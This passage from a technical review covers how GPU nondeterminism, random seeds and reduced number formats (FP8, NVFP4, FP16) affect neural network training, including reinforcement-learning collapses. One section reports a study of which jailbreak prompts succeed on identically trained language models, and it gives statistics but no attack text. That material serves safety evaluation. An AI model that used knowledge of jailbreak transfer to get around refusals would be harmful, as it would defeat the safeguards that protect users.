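Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, looked at how this sensitivity changes over a run. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, slightly perturbed the copy's weights, and trained both versions to the end with deterministic arithmetic and the same data order. To compare the two finished networks, with weights θ and θ′, they used the loss barrier:

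barrier = largest value of [ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)] for α between 0 and 1

Here ℓ is the loss on the training data. The formula measures how much worse the networks' weights perform when mixed, in every proportion, than the two original networks do. A barrier of zero means training has brought both copies to the same region of good solutions, and a high barrier means they have settled in different regions.

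Perturbing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect when applied only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large ones, a tenth the size of the initial weights, had any effect. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and using a wider, shallower network made training more stable, but perturbations at the first step still produced a barrier.

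Summers and Dinneen trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then switched on the randomness, and the final models varied nearly as much as before. This may not contradict the result from Kwok and colleagues, who made only a single change, because Summers and Dinneen left the randomness on for the rest of the run. Summers and Dinneen also measured the spread in accuracy, and two networks with no barrier between them can still differ on individual examples. Both results apply to GPU nondeterminism, which starts at the first step, when training is most sensitive, and continues to the last.

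Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random weights, which suggests that rounding differences matter more in pretraining than in post-training. But language models were sometimes less stable after more pretraining. For BERT, an early model that researchers adapt to specific tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the least stable on two of five tasks. More pretraining could also make OLMo, an open language model, less stable during fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

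### Steady averages and unsteady predictions

*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) separated the randomness that developers choose, such as random initial weights, from the randomness that chips and software introduce. A standard image classifier trained on ImageNet had an accuracy of 76.6% whichever source varied, and accuracy varied by no more than 0.1 points. But two models disagreed on 14.68% of the images when only the randomness from chips and software varied, and on 14.89% when only the chosen randomness did.

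One of their experiments isolates the effect of reduction order. They trained small classifiers on Google's TPU chips, which give the same result every time they run the same program on the same inputs. They put all 50,000 training images into one batch and changed only the order of the images within it. With exact arithmetic the order would not matter, because each update uses the sum over the whole batch. The trained models still made different predictions.

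The average can stay the same because errors on different examples largely cancel out. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. To check whether the better runs had produced better models, Jordan split the test images in two. Runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Jordan estimated that on an unlimited supply of similar images, accuracy would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

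In these runs, a mistake on one image said almost nothing about mistakes on others. For example, 36.2% of the models got one particular image right and 60.7% got another right. If the two were independent, 21.97% of models would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. When errors are independent, the standard deviation of the test score is

(1/n) × √(ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ))

where n is the number of test examples and εᵢ is the share of runs that get example i wrong.

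We can apply this formula to a hypothetical safety test of 1,000 harmful prompts. Suppose the model from every run refuses the same 800 prompts and has an independent 50% chance of refusing each of the other 200. The refusal rate would be close to 90% in every run, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, but any two models would disagree on about 100 prompts. A developer who compared only the refusal rates would conclude that the models were equivalent.

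Jordan reproduced the one-bit result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) trained a small language model seven more times and found that randomness in the training loop had little effect on the loss, while the initial weights affected it quite a lot. The sample is small, and the result concerns only the average error.

Even averages can vary more in some settings. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. For an image classifier trained on photographs, it was 0.034 points on photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Safety tests may be more like the sketches, since prompts written to get around a model's training are often unlike the text it was trained on.

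Accuracy on small groups within a dataset also varies more between runs than overall accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues found that accuracy on a single class varied up to 4 times as much as overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, and up to 23 times as much on CIFAR-100. Part of this difference arises because each class has fewer test images. If errors were independent, accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class, with a tenth of the test images, would vary about 3 times as much as overall accuracy, and accuracy on a CIFAR-100 class, with a hundredth of them, would vary 10 times as much.

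Zhuang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The rate at which the model missed the target attribute varied 4.6 times as much between runs for men as for the whole dataset. Men with that attribute made up only 0.8% of the data. They conclude that deterministic tools are critical for AI safety. But their experiments show that removing tooling noise alone would not be enough, because changing the random seed causes about as much disagreement.

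### Training on different types of GPU

In *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning*, Nelaturu, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) asked whether the choice of GPU affects some groups of people more than others. They trained image classifiers on four NVIDIA GPUs (the T4, V100, A100 and L4) with the same seeds, library versions and data order. Most runs used FP32, but those on CelebA used mixed precision.

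The experiments used three datasets. UTKFace contains faces with ethnicity labels. The faces in CelebA were sorted into four classes by sex and by whether the person had blond hair. CIFAR-10 has classes of equal size, so the experiments also used an unbalanced version with only a fifth of the ship images.

For each group, they compared the loss of a model trained on one GPU with the losses of models trained on the other GPUs, and called the largest difference the group's hardware sensitivity.

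| Dataset | Group | Hardware sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | White (largest group) | 0.034 |
| UTKFace | Others (smallest group) | 0.122 |
| CelebA | Women without blond hair (largest) | 0.025 |
| CelebA | Blond men (smallest) | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ships, full number of images | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ships, a fifth of the images | 0.046 |

The effect of changing the GPU on accuracy differed by 1.91 percentage points between the most and least affected groups on the unbalanced CIFAR-10, and by 2.34 points on CelebA.

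To explain the pattern, Nelaturu and colleagues derived a bound on a group's hardware sensitivity:

sensitivity ≤ g × ρ + ½ × λ × ρ² + smaller terms

Here ρ is the largest distance between the weights trained on the reference GPU and those trained on another GPU, g is the slope of the group's loss at the trained weights, and λ is the greatest curvature of that loss there. Training stops near a point where the slope of the total loss is zero. A large group dominates that total, so the slope of its loss is also close to zero, while a small group's loss may still be steep. On UTKFace the slope was 0.05 for the White group and 1.07 for Others. Curvature tends to be higher for groups with many examples near the boundary between two classes, where a slight shift in the boundary changes the predicted label.

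The team then added a penalty to the training objective for differences between groups in average distance from that boundary. This reduced the 1.91-point gap to 0.77 and the 2.34-point gap to 0.94.

It is less clear that the type of GPU caused the differences. The sensitivity measure compares runs on different GPUs without subtracting the difference between two runs on the same GPU. The experiments by Summers and Dinneen suggest that two runs on one T4 might differ about as much. The bound also relies on an approximation that works best when the two sets of weights are close, but runs that diverge early can settle in different regions. Nelaturu and colleagues report that the bound nevertheless closely matched the measured sensitivities. Whatever caused the differences, a fairness result from one training run may not hold for a model retrained with the same code on other hardware.

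### Refusals in 150 language models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues studied refusals directly in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026). They wanted to know whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to stop the model from refusing.

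The team started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models pretrained on 25 data recipes. A recipe is a source of text plus choices about how to filter and mix it. For each recipe, DataDecide includes three models of one billion parameters, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens with a different seed. The team ran the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, twice on each of these 75 base models. The two runs used different seeds, which changed only the order of the training examples. This produced 150 models.

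Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. WildGuard, a language model that classifies responses, labelled each answer as a refusal or not. This gave each model a non-refusal rate for every prompt, and the team compared pairs of models by correlating their rates across prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues estimated each model's reliability, which is how well its list would correlate with a second list from 20 fresh answers. They did so by comparing its odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. The corrected correlation between models a and b is

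corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of a × reliability of b)

For example, models from the same pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930 on the main data recipe and reliabilities of around 0.945. Dividing 0.930 by 0.945 gives 0.984.

Across all 25 recipes, the corrected correlation averaged 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from different pretraining seeds on the same data, and 0.779 between models from different data recipes. Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation about five times as much as also changing the data recipe did. The three correlations ranked in the same order in every recipe. The gap between the first two also appeared in models of 150 million and 300 million parameters, and when the team used different safety data.

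Much of the 0.811 correlation reflects what all the models have in common, since some requests are easier to refuse than others and some jailbreaks work better on every model. On a subset of prompts that combined 300 requests with 91 attack templates, the team subtracted the average effect of each request and each template. The gap between models from the same run and models from different seeds then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

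A ranking of attacks carries over less well between models with different pretraining seeds. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on a second model in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. Successful jailbreaks carry over better than the ranking. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another seed.

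WildGuard's labels are a weak point of the study. In a sample of 400 responses from the 150 models, it labelled about 55% as non-refusals, while human annotators labelled about 30% that way. Nearly all of its mistakes were refusals labelled as compliance. Such mistakes could inflate the correlation between models from the same run, because those models write similar answers and WildGuard may mislabel both. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. The uncorrected gap was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with WildGuard's. The interval for the gap with human labels, 0.036 to 0.294, is wide but excludes zero.

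### How often a model fails

The data recipe affects how often a model fails to refuse much more than it affects which prompts succeed. Chang and colleagues took each model's average non-refusal rate, adjusted it for WildGuard's errors, and split up the variance between models. The data recipe explained 49% of the variance, the base model within a recipe 32%, and the post-training seed 19%. These shares are uncertain because there were only 25 recipes, and the interval for the data recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

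The training run also affects the average, so comparing two recipes using only one model of each can give the wrong result. In 23.4% of the team's single-model comparisons, the two recipes ranked in the opposite order from when the team used all six models per recipe.

The average refusal rate is also less stable than the work on image classifiers suggests. By WildGuard's labels, a single model's average typically lies 3.44 percentage points from the long-run average for its recipe. If prompts varied independently between runs, as the images in Jordan's experiment nearly did, the standard deviation of the average over 3,212 prompts would be at most 0.9 points. Refusals on different prompts must therefore tend to change together across runs, so that one run produces a model that is somewhat more compliant on many prompts. Adding prompts to a test can't average out this variation, because it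 comes from the training run.

### Rerunning pretraining with the same seed

All the pretraining runs compared so far differ in their seed. To remove that difference, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of DataDecide's base models twice more from the same seed, on their own H200 GPUs. Each rerun took about four days on eight GPUs. They confirmed that the reruns started from weights bit-for-bit identical to the original's and read the data in the same order.

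The reruns differed from the original DataDecide run in GPU type and in library versions, which the team could not match exactly. The two reruns used the same seed, code, settings, software and GPU type, so only GPU nondeterminism could make them differ from each other.

The researchers also made shorter test runs from this seed to see when the weights first differ. After the first training step, 93 to 96 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed, by about 0.00025% of their size. By step 100 the difference was about 2%, and it was nearly the same whether the two runs used the same machine or different machines with the same type of GPU. They suspect that the backward pass of attention causes the difference but did not isolate the cause.

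In the full runs, the first rerun's final weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed would be. An ordinary check of training would not have revealed this difference, because the loss on held-out text stayed close to that of DataDecide's three runs.

The team then post-trained each base model in the same way with four seeds and compared the resulting models' refusals. For the main data recipe, the corrected correlations were as follows.

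| Relation between the two models' pretraining | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| Two reruns, same seed, GPU type and software | 0.851 |
| First rerun and original, same seed | 0.839 |
| Second rerun and original, same seed | 0.842 |
| Different seeds, same data | 0.814 |

The three same-seed comparisons average 0.844 (interval 0.835 to 0.853). This is 0.030 above the figure for different seeds and 0.141 below the figure for models that share a run. Repeating pretraining from the same seed therefore has nearly as large an effect on which jailbreaks work as choosing a new seed.

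Even the advantage of 0.030 may overstate the seed's contribution, because the first rerun also agreed unusually well with DataDecide's two models from other seeds, at 0.827 and 0.829. Its agreement with the original is only 0.011 higher than those figures. The team also did two more pretraining runs, one with the original's initial weights and the other with its data order. Neither factor alone detectably increased agreement with the original.

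The two reruns let us separate the effect of changing hardware and software from that of ordinary nondeterminism. Agreement between the reruns was 0.011 higher than agreement between the first rerun and the original, with an interval of −0.001 to 0.023. The interval includes zero, so the experiment did not detect any further loss of agreement from the change of setup. Agreement was 0.985 between models from the same run but 0.851 between models from the two reruns, a drop of 0.134 with no change of hardware or software. GPU nondeterminism alone can therefore produce most of the difference between seeds.

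A change of chip adds little difference between two runs that have already diverged because of nondeterminism. But if a developer made training deterministic on each type of GPU, a change of chip could still start the same divergence. Whether the divergence comes from nondeterminism or a change of chip, a model retrained from its recorded seed needs its own jailbreak tests.

The results were less clear when the runs were compared on which harmless prompts the model wrongly refused. Agreement was 0.839 between the two reruns but only 0.793 between the first rerun and the original. The difference of 0.047 has an interval of 0.027 to 0.066, which excludes zero. Hardware or software could have caused it, but the second rerun agreed with the original at 0.825, so much of the difference may come from one unusual run.

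It is hard to draw stronger conclusions from only two full reruns of one base model. The intervals come from resampling the prompts, so they show how the figures might change with other prompts. They leave out the variation from training another model, which could be larger. For example, the three pairs of DataDecide models with different seeds ranged from 0.793 to 0.833. A second classifier, Qwen3Guard, gave an average of 0.859 for the same-seed pairs and 0.841 for the different-seed pairs, so the slightly higher figure for same-seed pairs does not depend on WildGuard alone. The team's human labels did not cover the reruns.

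The models are also small by current standards. Chang and colleagues point to ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues pretrained, using about 15,000 GPU-hours each. Those runs used different seeds for the initial weights, so they don't measure how far two large runs with the same seed would diverge. The gap between models that share a run and models that don't was somewhat smaller at one billion parameters than at 150 or 300 million, but three sizes from one family are too few to predict the gap in a model hundreds of times larger.

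### Repeating only the post-training

Nondeterminism had much less effect when Chang and colleagues kept the pretrained models and repeated only the later training. They post-trained twelve models a second time with the same seeds. They also changed how the eight GPUs divided the work during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. This changed the order and grouping of sums but not the number formats.

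The weights again differed, but only about a quarter as much as with a new post-training seed. The old and new models' refusals were practically indistinguishable, with a corrected correlation of 0.9999 (interval 0.9988 to 1.0012). The overall refusal rate on each of seven prompt collections changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. In a separate check on another base model, the team repeated the second stage of post-training with nothing changed and got a corrected correlation of 0.997.

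These results fit the finding by Kwok and colleagues that pretrained networks are usually far more stable than new ones. They suggest that a developer who repeats post-training from a saved base model can expect nearly the same refusals, at least when post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers. Chang and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning, where a difference in one token generated early on can change what the model learns from next.

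## Experiments that change the number format used in training

Reruns of pretraining differ only in rounding that the developer never chose, whereas a developer who moves training to a coarser number format deliberately accepts much larger rounding errors. The unit roundoff of BF16 is 65,536 times that of FP32, and that of the FP8 format E4M3 is 16 times larger again. In return, chips multiply the numbers faster and spend less time moving them through memory. Researchers have compared formats mainly by whether training still works, meaning that pretraining reaches as low a loss as before, or that the reward in reinforcement learning rises without collapsing.

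### Mixed precision, step by step

In mixed-precision training, the program stores some numbers coarsely and others finely. One training step usually goes like this:

1. The program keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32, along with the running averages that the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) needs.
2. It rounds the weights and the incoming activations to the low format, for example FP8.
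3. The matrix unit multiplies the rounded numbers, adds the products with more bits, and returns the result in BF16 or FP32.
4. Operations between the matrix products, such as normalization, stay in BF16 or FP32.
5. The backward pass rounds and multiplies the gradients in the same way.
6. The optimizer updates the FP32 master copy.

Each linear layer needs three matrix products. If X stands for the activations, W for the weights and G for the gradient arriving from the next layer, they are

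output = X W

gradient for the previous layer = G Wᵀ

gradient for the weights = Xᵀ G

Formats with few exponent bits also need scaling factors. The smallest positive number in E4M3 is about 0.002, so a gradient of 0.0007 would round to zero. To prevent this, the program divides each block of numbers by a factor that brings its largest value to 448, the top of the E4M3 range. If 0.0007 is the largest value in its block, the factor is 0.0000015625. Another value in the block, 0.00007, then becomes 44.8, which rounds to 44 and represents 0.00006875. After multiplying two scaled inputs, the program multiplies the result by both inputs' factors to undo the scaling.

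The newest pretraining experiments use NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Apart from the sign, an NVFP4 number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, and each block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor. With so few values, ordinary rounding introduces too much error, so developers have added several techniques. Stochastic rounding turns 2.2 into 3 a fifth of the time and into 2 otherwise, so the average is still 2.2. Random Hadamard transforms rotate a block to spread an outlier over its neighbours, for example turning (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Rotating both factors of a product in the same way leaves the product unchanged apart from rounding.

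The Four Over Six method chooses, for each block, whether to scale the largest value to 6 or to 4. Suppose the two largest values in a block are 12 and 10. Scaling 12 to 6 turns 10 into 5, which must round to 4 or 6, so the error is 2 after scaling back. Scaling 12 to 4 turns 10 into 3.33, which rounds to 3 and becomes 9 after scaling back, so the error is 1.

### Pretraining in FP8 and in 4 bits

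DeepSeek trained its V3 model in FP8 in 2024. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first successful use of FP8 training on an industrial scale. DeepSeek used the E4M3 variant of FP8 in both the forward and backward passes, with one scaling factor for every 128 activations and one for every 128 × 128 block of weights. Qiu and colleagues regard FP8 pretraining as settled if the developer chooses suitable formats and scaling rules.

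Scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, offer one way to express how much lower precision degrades a model. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work that linked rounding in the forward pass to how efficiently a model uses its parameters, and bias in the backward pass to how efficiently it uses its data. Under such a law, a model trained with coarse rounding in the forward pass performs like a somewhat smaller model, and one trained with biased gradients performs as if it had seen less text.

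NVIDIA has published most of the large comparisons. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), its engineers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an FP8 version. The losses stayed close, and a small gap late in training shrank if the last phase ran in BF16. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) compares NVFP4 with BF16 instead and reports stable 4-bit pretraining for up to 25 trillion tokens. It also notes that earlier NVFP4 work simulated the format by rounding numbers to 4 bits and multiplying them in BF16. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) covers smaller models and adds a correction for outliers that cut the loss gap from 0.939% to 0.588%.

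| Comparison with BF16 | Model | Training tokens | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion parameters | 60 billion | 0.588% |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | mixture of experts, 8 billion parameters active per token | 1 trillion | under 0.6% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | mixture of experts, 32 billion parameters, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | under 0.81% |
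| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion | under 1.2% |

These gaps correspond to small differences in predictions. The 1.3-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.1686 in BF16 and 2.1814 in NVFP4. That difference of 0.0128 means the 4-bit model assigned the correct next token about 1.3% less probability, on geometric average. The larger Nemotron model scored about the same on standard ability tests whichever format NVIDIA trained it in. NVIDIA ran those tests in BF16, so they measure the effect of 4-bit training on the weights, but not how the model behaves when served in 4 bits.

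All four models in the table kept their master weights and many operations in higher precision than 4 bits. Agrusa and colleagues also kept the last 15% of the layers in BF16. When they quantized every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, which a shorter experiment would not have shown. The ranking of their recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first.

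Agrusa and colleagues ran the same training recipe three times to see how much results vary when the number format stays the same. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the three training losses differed by only 0.027%, but scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, differed by 9.8% of the best score, or about three percentage points. Repeated runs of image classifiers also had similar average losses but larger differences in what the models got right.

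Their tests covered knowledge, mathematics, common sense, code and reading comprehension, but not refusals. Chang and colleagues found that two models pretrained with the same seed and format are vulnerable to different jailbreaks. One BF16 model and one NVFP4 model would therefore probably differ in this way even if the format had no effect, so comparing the safety of models trained in two formats would take more runs than comparing their loss. Researchers would have to pretrain several models in each format, give them all the same safety training, and check whether models trained in different formats differ more than models trained in the same format.

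### One set of weights, two sets of probabilities

Pretraining learns from fixed text. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, so a rounding error can also change the training data. The program that generates the answers, often vLLM, and the one that computes the updates disagree about how probable each token was. Suppose that for token t of an answer the generator computes a probability q_t and the trainer, from the same weights, computes p_t. The ratio for that token, and for a whole answer of T tokens, is

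k_t = p_t / q_t

K = k₁ × k₂ × … × k_T

If the trainer's probability were 0.1% lower at every token, K would fall to about 1/3,000 over 8,000 tokens. If the logarithms of the ratios instead varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, they would mostly cancel, and K would typically be between about 0.4 and 2.4.

Measurements show that the cancellation is incomplete. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model write 512 answers in BF16, averaging 5,587 tokens each. The generator's log-probability exceeded the trainer's by an average of 0.00065 per token. This adds up to 3.65 over an average answer, so the trainer assigned a typical answer a probability about 39 times lower than the generator did.

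Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, found that the generator and trainer assigned similar token probabilities at most positions, but in some batches the largest gap in log-probability was near 1.0, or a factor of 2.7 in probability. In one answer by Qwen3-8B, the generator continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's first choice from the same weights was a colon and a new line.

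Developers call training on-policy when the answers come from the model they are updating, so the mismatch makes it off-policy. This distorts the updates. For example, a model might be choosing between two tokens, A and B, where the generator gives each a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives A 0.52 and B 0.48. Both tokens earn a reward of 1, so training should favor neither. The update raises A's logit by 1 − 0.52 = 0.48 when the generator picks A and lowers it by 0.52 when the generator picks B. The generator picks them equally often, so the average change is 0.50 × 0.48 − 0.50 × 0.52 = −0.02. If the answers had been sampled with the trainer's probabilities, the average would have been 0.52 × 0.48 − 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.

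This push moves the trainer towards the generator when the reward is positive, and away from it, widening the gap, when the reward is negative. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that subtracting the average reward for each question does not remove the problem, because an unfinished answer heading for a correct result still has an above-average expected reward, and one that already contains an error has a below-average one.

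Zhong and colleagues found that a run with an ordinary generator lost most of its gains after step 280, while a run whose generator matched the trainer bit for bit kept improving. They also tested GRPO, a common algorithm that scores several answers to a question against their average. GRPO limits each update by "clipping", or ignoring changes in a token's probability beyond a set size. In the usual implementation, the trainer computes both the old and the new probability, so their ratio starts at exactly 1 and clipping cannot detect the mismatch between generator and trainer. With GRPO, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. The standard measure of how much the model had changed stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, so it did not reveal the early decline.

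Using the generator's probabilities as the old probabilities avoided a complete collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The trainer improved its own version of the model, but those improvements did not always carry over to the version that wrote the answers. In the first ten steps of a small test, 17.3% of the tokens changed probability in the opposite direction from what their reward should have produced.

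### The case for FP16

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) proposed using FP16 instead of BF16 in both the generator and the trainer. FP16 stores three more bits of the significand, so its rounding steps are eight times finer. Suppose the generator computes 1.0038 and the trainer computes 1.0040 for the same quantity. BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078, and the midpoint lies between the two values, so BF16 rounds the first to 1 and the second to 1.0078. FP16 rounds both to 1.0039. Two values can still fall on opposite sides of an FP16 midpoint, but the resulting difference is eight times smaller.

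BF16 replaced FP16 because it covers a wider range of values. A gradient of 0.00000001 rounds to zero in FP16. Programs avoid this with loss scaling. They multiply the loss by a large factor, such as 65,536, which enlarges every gradient equally, then divide the gradients by the same factor before the update. If a gradient overflows, the program lowers the factor. All the chips have to use the same factor, which complicates training on large clusters. BF16 made loss scaling unnecessary. Qi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning needs the wide range less than pretraining does, because the sizes of weights and activations have already stabilized.

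In a first measurement, which involved no training, the mismatch for long answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. The format hardly affected how well the finished model solved problems. With up to 32,000 tokens per answer, it solved 29.9% of the AIME 2024 competition problems in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32.

The team trained the model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Any sound algorithm should eventually reach nearly 100% accuracy on such a set. The team ran the experiments in two software frameworks, VeRL and Oat, to rule out a bug in either.

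In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one framework and 84% in the other before collapsing. Correcting each token's weight, as described below, raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but the runs still collapsed. Training stayed stable only with a correction based on whole answers, which learned slowly and reached 95% on the training problems and 34% on AIME 2024. In FP16, a basic policy-gradient algorithm reached 99% on the training problems and 39% on AIME 2024, and the differences between algorithms nearly disappeared. In the runs that collapsed, the mismatch grew beforehand.

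FP16 also did better with a 14-billion-parameter model, a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, a model from the Llama family and a run that trained only small add-on matrices. In another test, the team kept training in BF16 and raised only the generator's precision. With an FP32 generator the run was fully stable, though generation took nearly three times as long. Training in BF16 was therefore not enough by itself to cause a collapse in this test.

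### FP16 runs that collapsed

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute that precision is the root of the problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base in BF16, and the 4B model collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch rose. Lowering the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 kept the mismatch under control and training stable. If the mismatch were only fixed rounding noise, the size of the updates should not affect it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that large updates move the weights into regions where small numerical errors have bigger effects.

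Their remedy is to lower the learning rate during the run. In both models the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100, well before the collapse. The team derived a bound on the error that the mismatch causes in the gradient:

error ≤ C × T²

Here T is the length of the answer, and C depends on the mismatch per token. The bound grows with the square of T, so tripling the length raises it ninefold. One factor of T comes from adding up the errors of all tokens. The other arises because the later a token is, the more the text before it would differ between the two programs.

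A lower learning rate helps because, for small rates, the progress from a step shrinks in proportion to the rate, while the damage from noise shrinks with the square of the rate. The schedule halves the rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. Zhang and colleagues recommend an interval of 1.8 times the number of steps before the answers suddenly lengthen. That rule comes from only two models. On the smaller one, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented collapse, but an interval of 250 did not.

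They then switched to FP16. Training collapsed much as it had in BF16, and the same schedule stabilized it.

| | Qi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.5 billion parameters in the main test, four others up to 30 billion | 4 and 8 billion parameters; the FP16 run's model is not named |
| Training problems | 1,460 in the main test, all known to be solvable | about 13,000 |
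| Answers per problem | 8 in the main test | 16 |
| Updates per batch of answers | 4 in the main test | 1 |
| Evidence on FP16 | several algorithms and models, two frameworks | one experiment |

Qi and colleagues changed only the number format, and did so in many settings, which is good evidence that BF16 rounding contributes to collapses and that FP16 often prevents them. One FP16 collapse shows that FP16 does not always prevent them, but not that precision is unimportant. Finding a learning rate that stabilizes training also does not necessarily identify what made it unstable. The two results are compatible if rounding starts the mismatch and large updates make it grow.

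Later work suggests that agreement between the generator and the trainer matters more than precision. Ke and colleagues ran each program in two modes. In "compiled" mode, software fuses several operations into one kernel, which can keep intermediate values in FP32. In "eager" mode, separate kernels round those values to BF16 along the way. Training was stable when the two programs' modes matched and collapsed when they differed. With an eager trainer, switching the generator from compiled to eager mode made training stable, even though it added rounding.

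They then kept the generator compiled and changed only where the trainer rounds. Using FP32 for the calculation that encodes each token's position, as the generator did, prevented collapse in all four Qwen models they tried and slowed the training computation by about 1 to 2%. It reduced the average mismatch by only 3 to 22% in the three models they measured. In the example above, the trainer would still give a typical answer a probability 17 times lower than the generator did, instead of 39 times lower. The average size of the mismatch therefore cannot fully explain the collapses, and errors at some points in the network may do more harm than others. All the models belong to one family, so it is unclear whether other families are sensitive to the same calculation.

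Mixture-of-experts models gain less from FP16 in some tests. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained three of them on school mathematics, with three seeds each. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 31.02% with FP16 and 30.99% without any correction for the first model, 36.07% and 35.83% for the second, and 68.53% and 68.26% for the third. These differences are within the variation between seeds. However, the uncorrected runs all ended above their starting points, so there was no collapse for FP16 to prevent.

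Researchers also disagree about whether the numerical mismatch grows. Li and colleagues separated it from the lag that arises when the generator works with old weights:

log(p_new / q) = log(p_new / p_old) + log(p_old / q)

Here p_new comes from the trainer's current weights and p_old from the trainer running the generator's older weights. The last term contains only numerical differences, and it stayed roughly constant in their 40-step runs. The collapse that Zhang and colleagues describe came at around step 300, so the two findings may apply to different stages of training.

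### Reweighting, masking and replaying routes

Developers who can't make the two programs compute the same probabilities can correct the update instead. In importance weighting, the trainer multiplies each token's contribution by k_t = p_t / q_t, so tokens the generator picked too often count less and those it picked too rarely count more. In the example with tokens A and B, the weights are 1.04 and 0.96, and the average push becomes 0.50 × 1.04 × 0.48 − 0.50 × 0.96 × 0.52 = 0.

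Exact weights can be very large. If the generator gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.05, that token counts fifty times. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that tokens with weights above 1 caused 99.96% of the variance in the weights. Developers therefore limit them in one of two ways:

- Truncated importance sampling caps the weight, often at 2, so the token in this example would count twice.
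- Masking drops the token when its weight is outside a permitted range.

Both reduce noise but make the update slightly wrong on average. Applying the weight K to a whole answer accounts for the different beginnings the two programs would have written. But when the typical K is 1/39, most answers have almost no effect on the update and a few dominate it, which helps explain why training with the answer-level correction was so slow in the main test of FP16 against BF16. Qi and colleagues estimate that calculating the extra probabilities increases training compute by about 25%.

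No correction has worked best in every study. Capping token weights failed to prevent collapse in Qi and colleagues' experiments, but it was the only correction that prevented it in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Zhong and colleagues came closest to their mismatch-free run by capping token weights and discarding answers with a large total mismatch.

The choice of cap can matter more than whether there is one. Yu and colleagues proposed a cap that depends on the trainer's confidence:

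weight = smaller of k and 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p)

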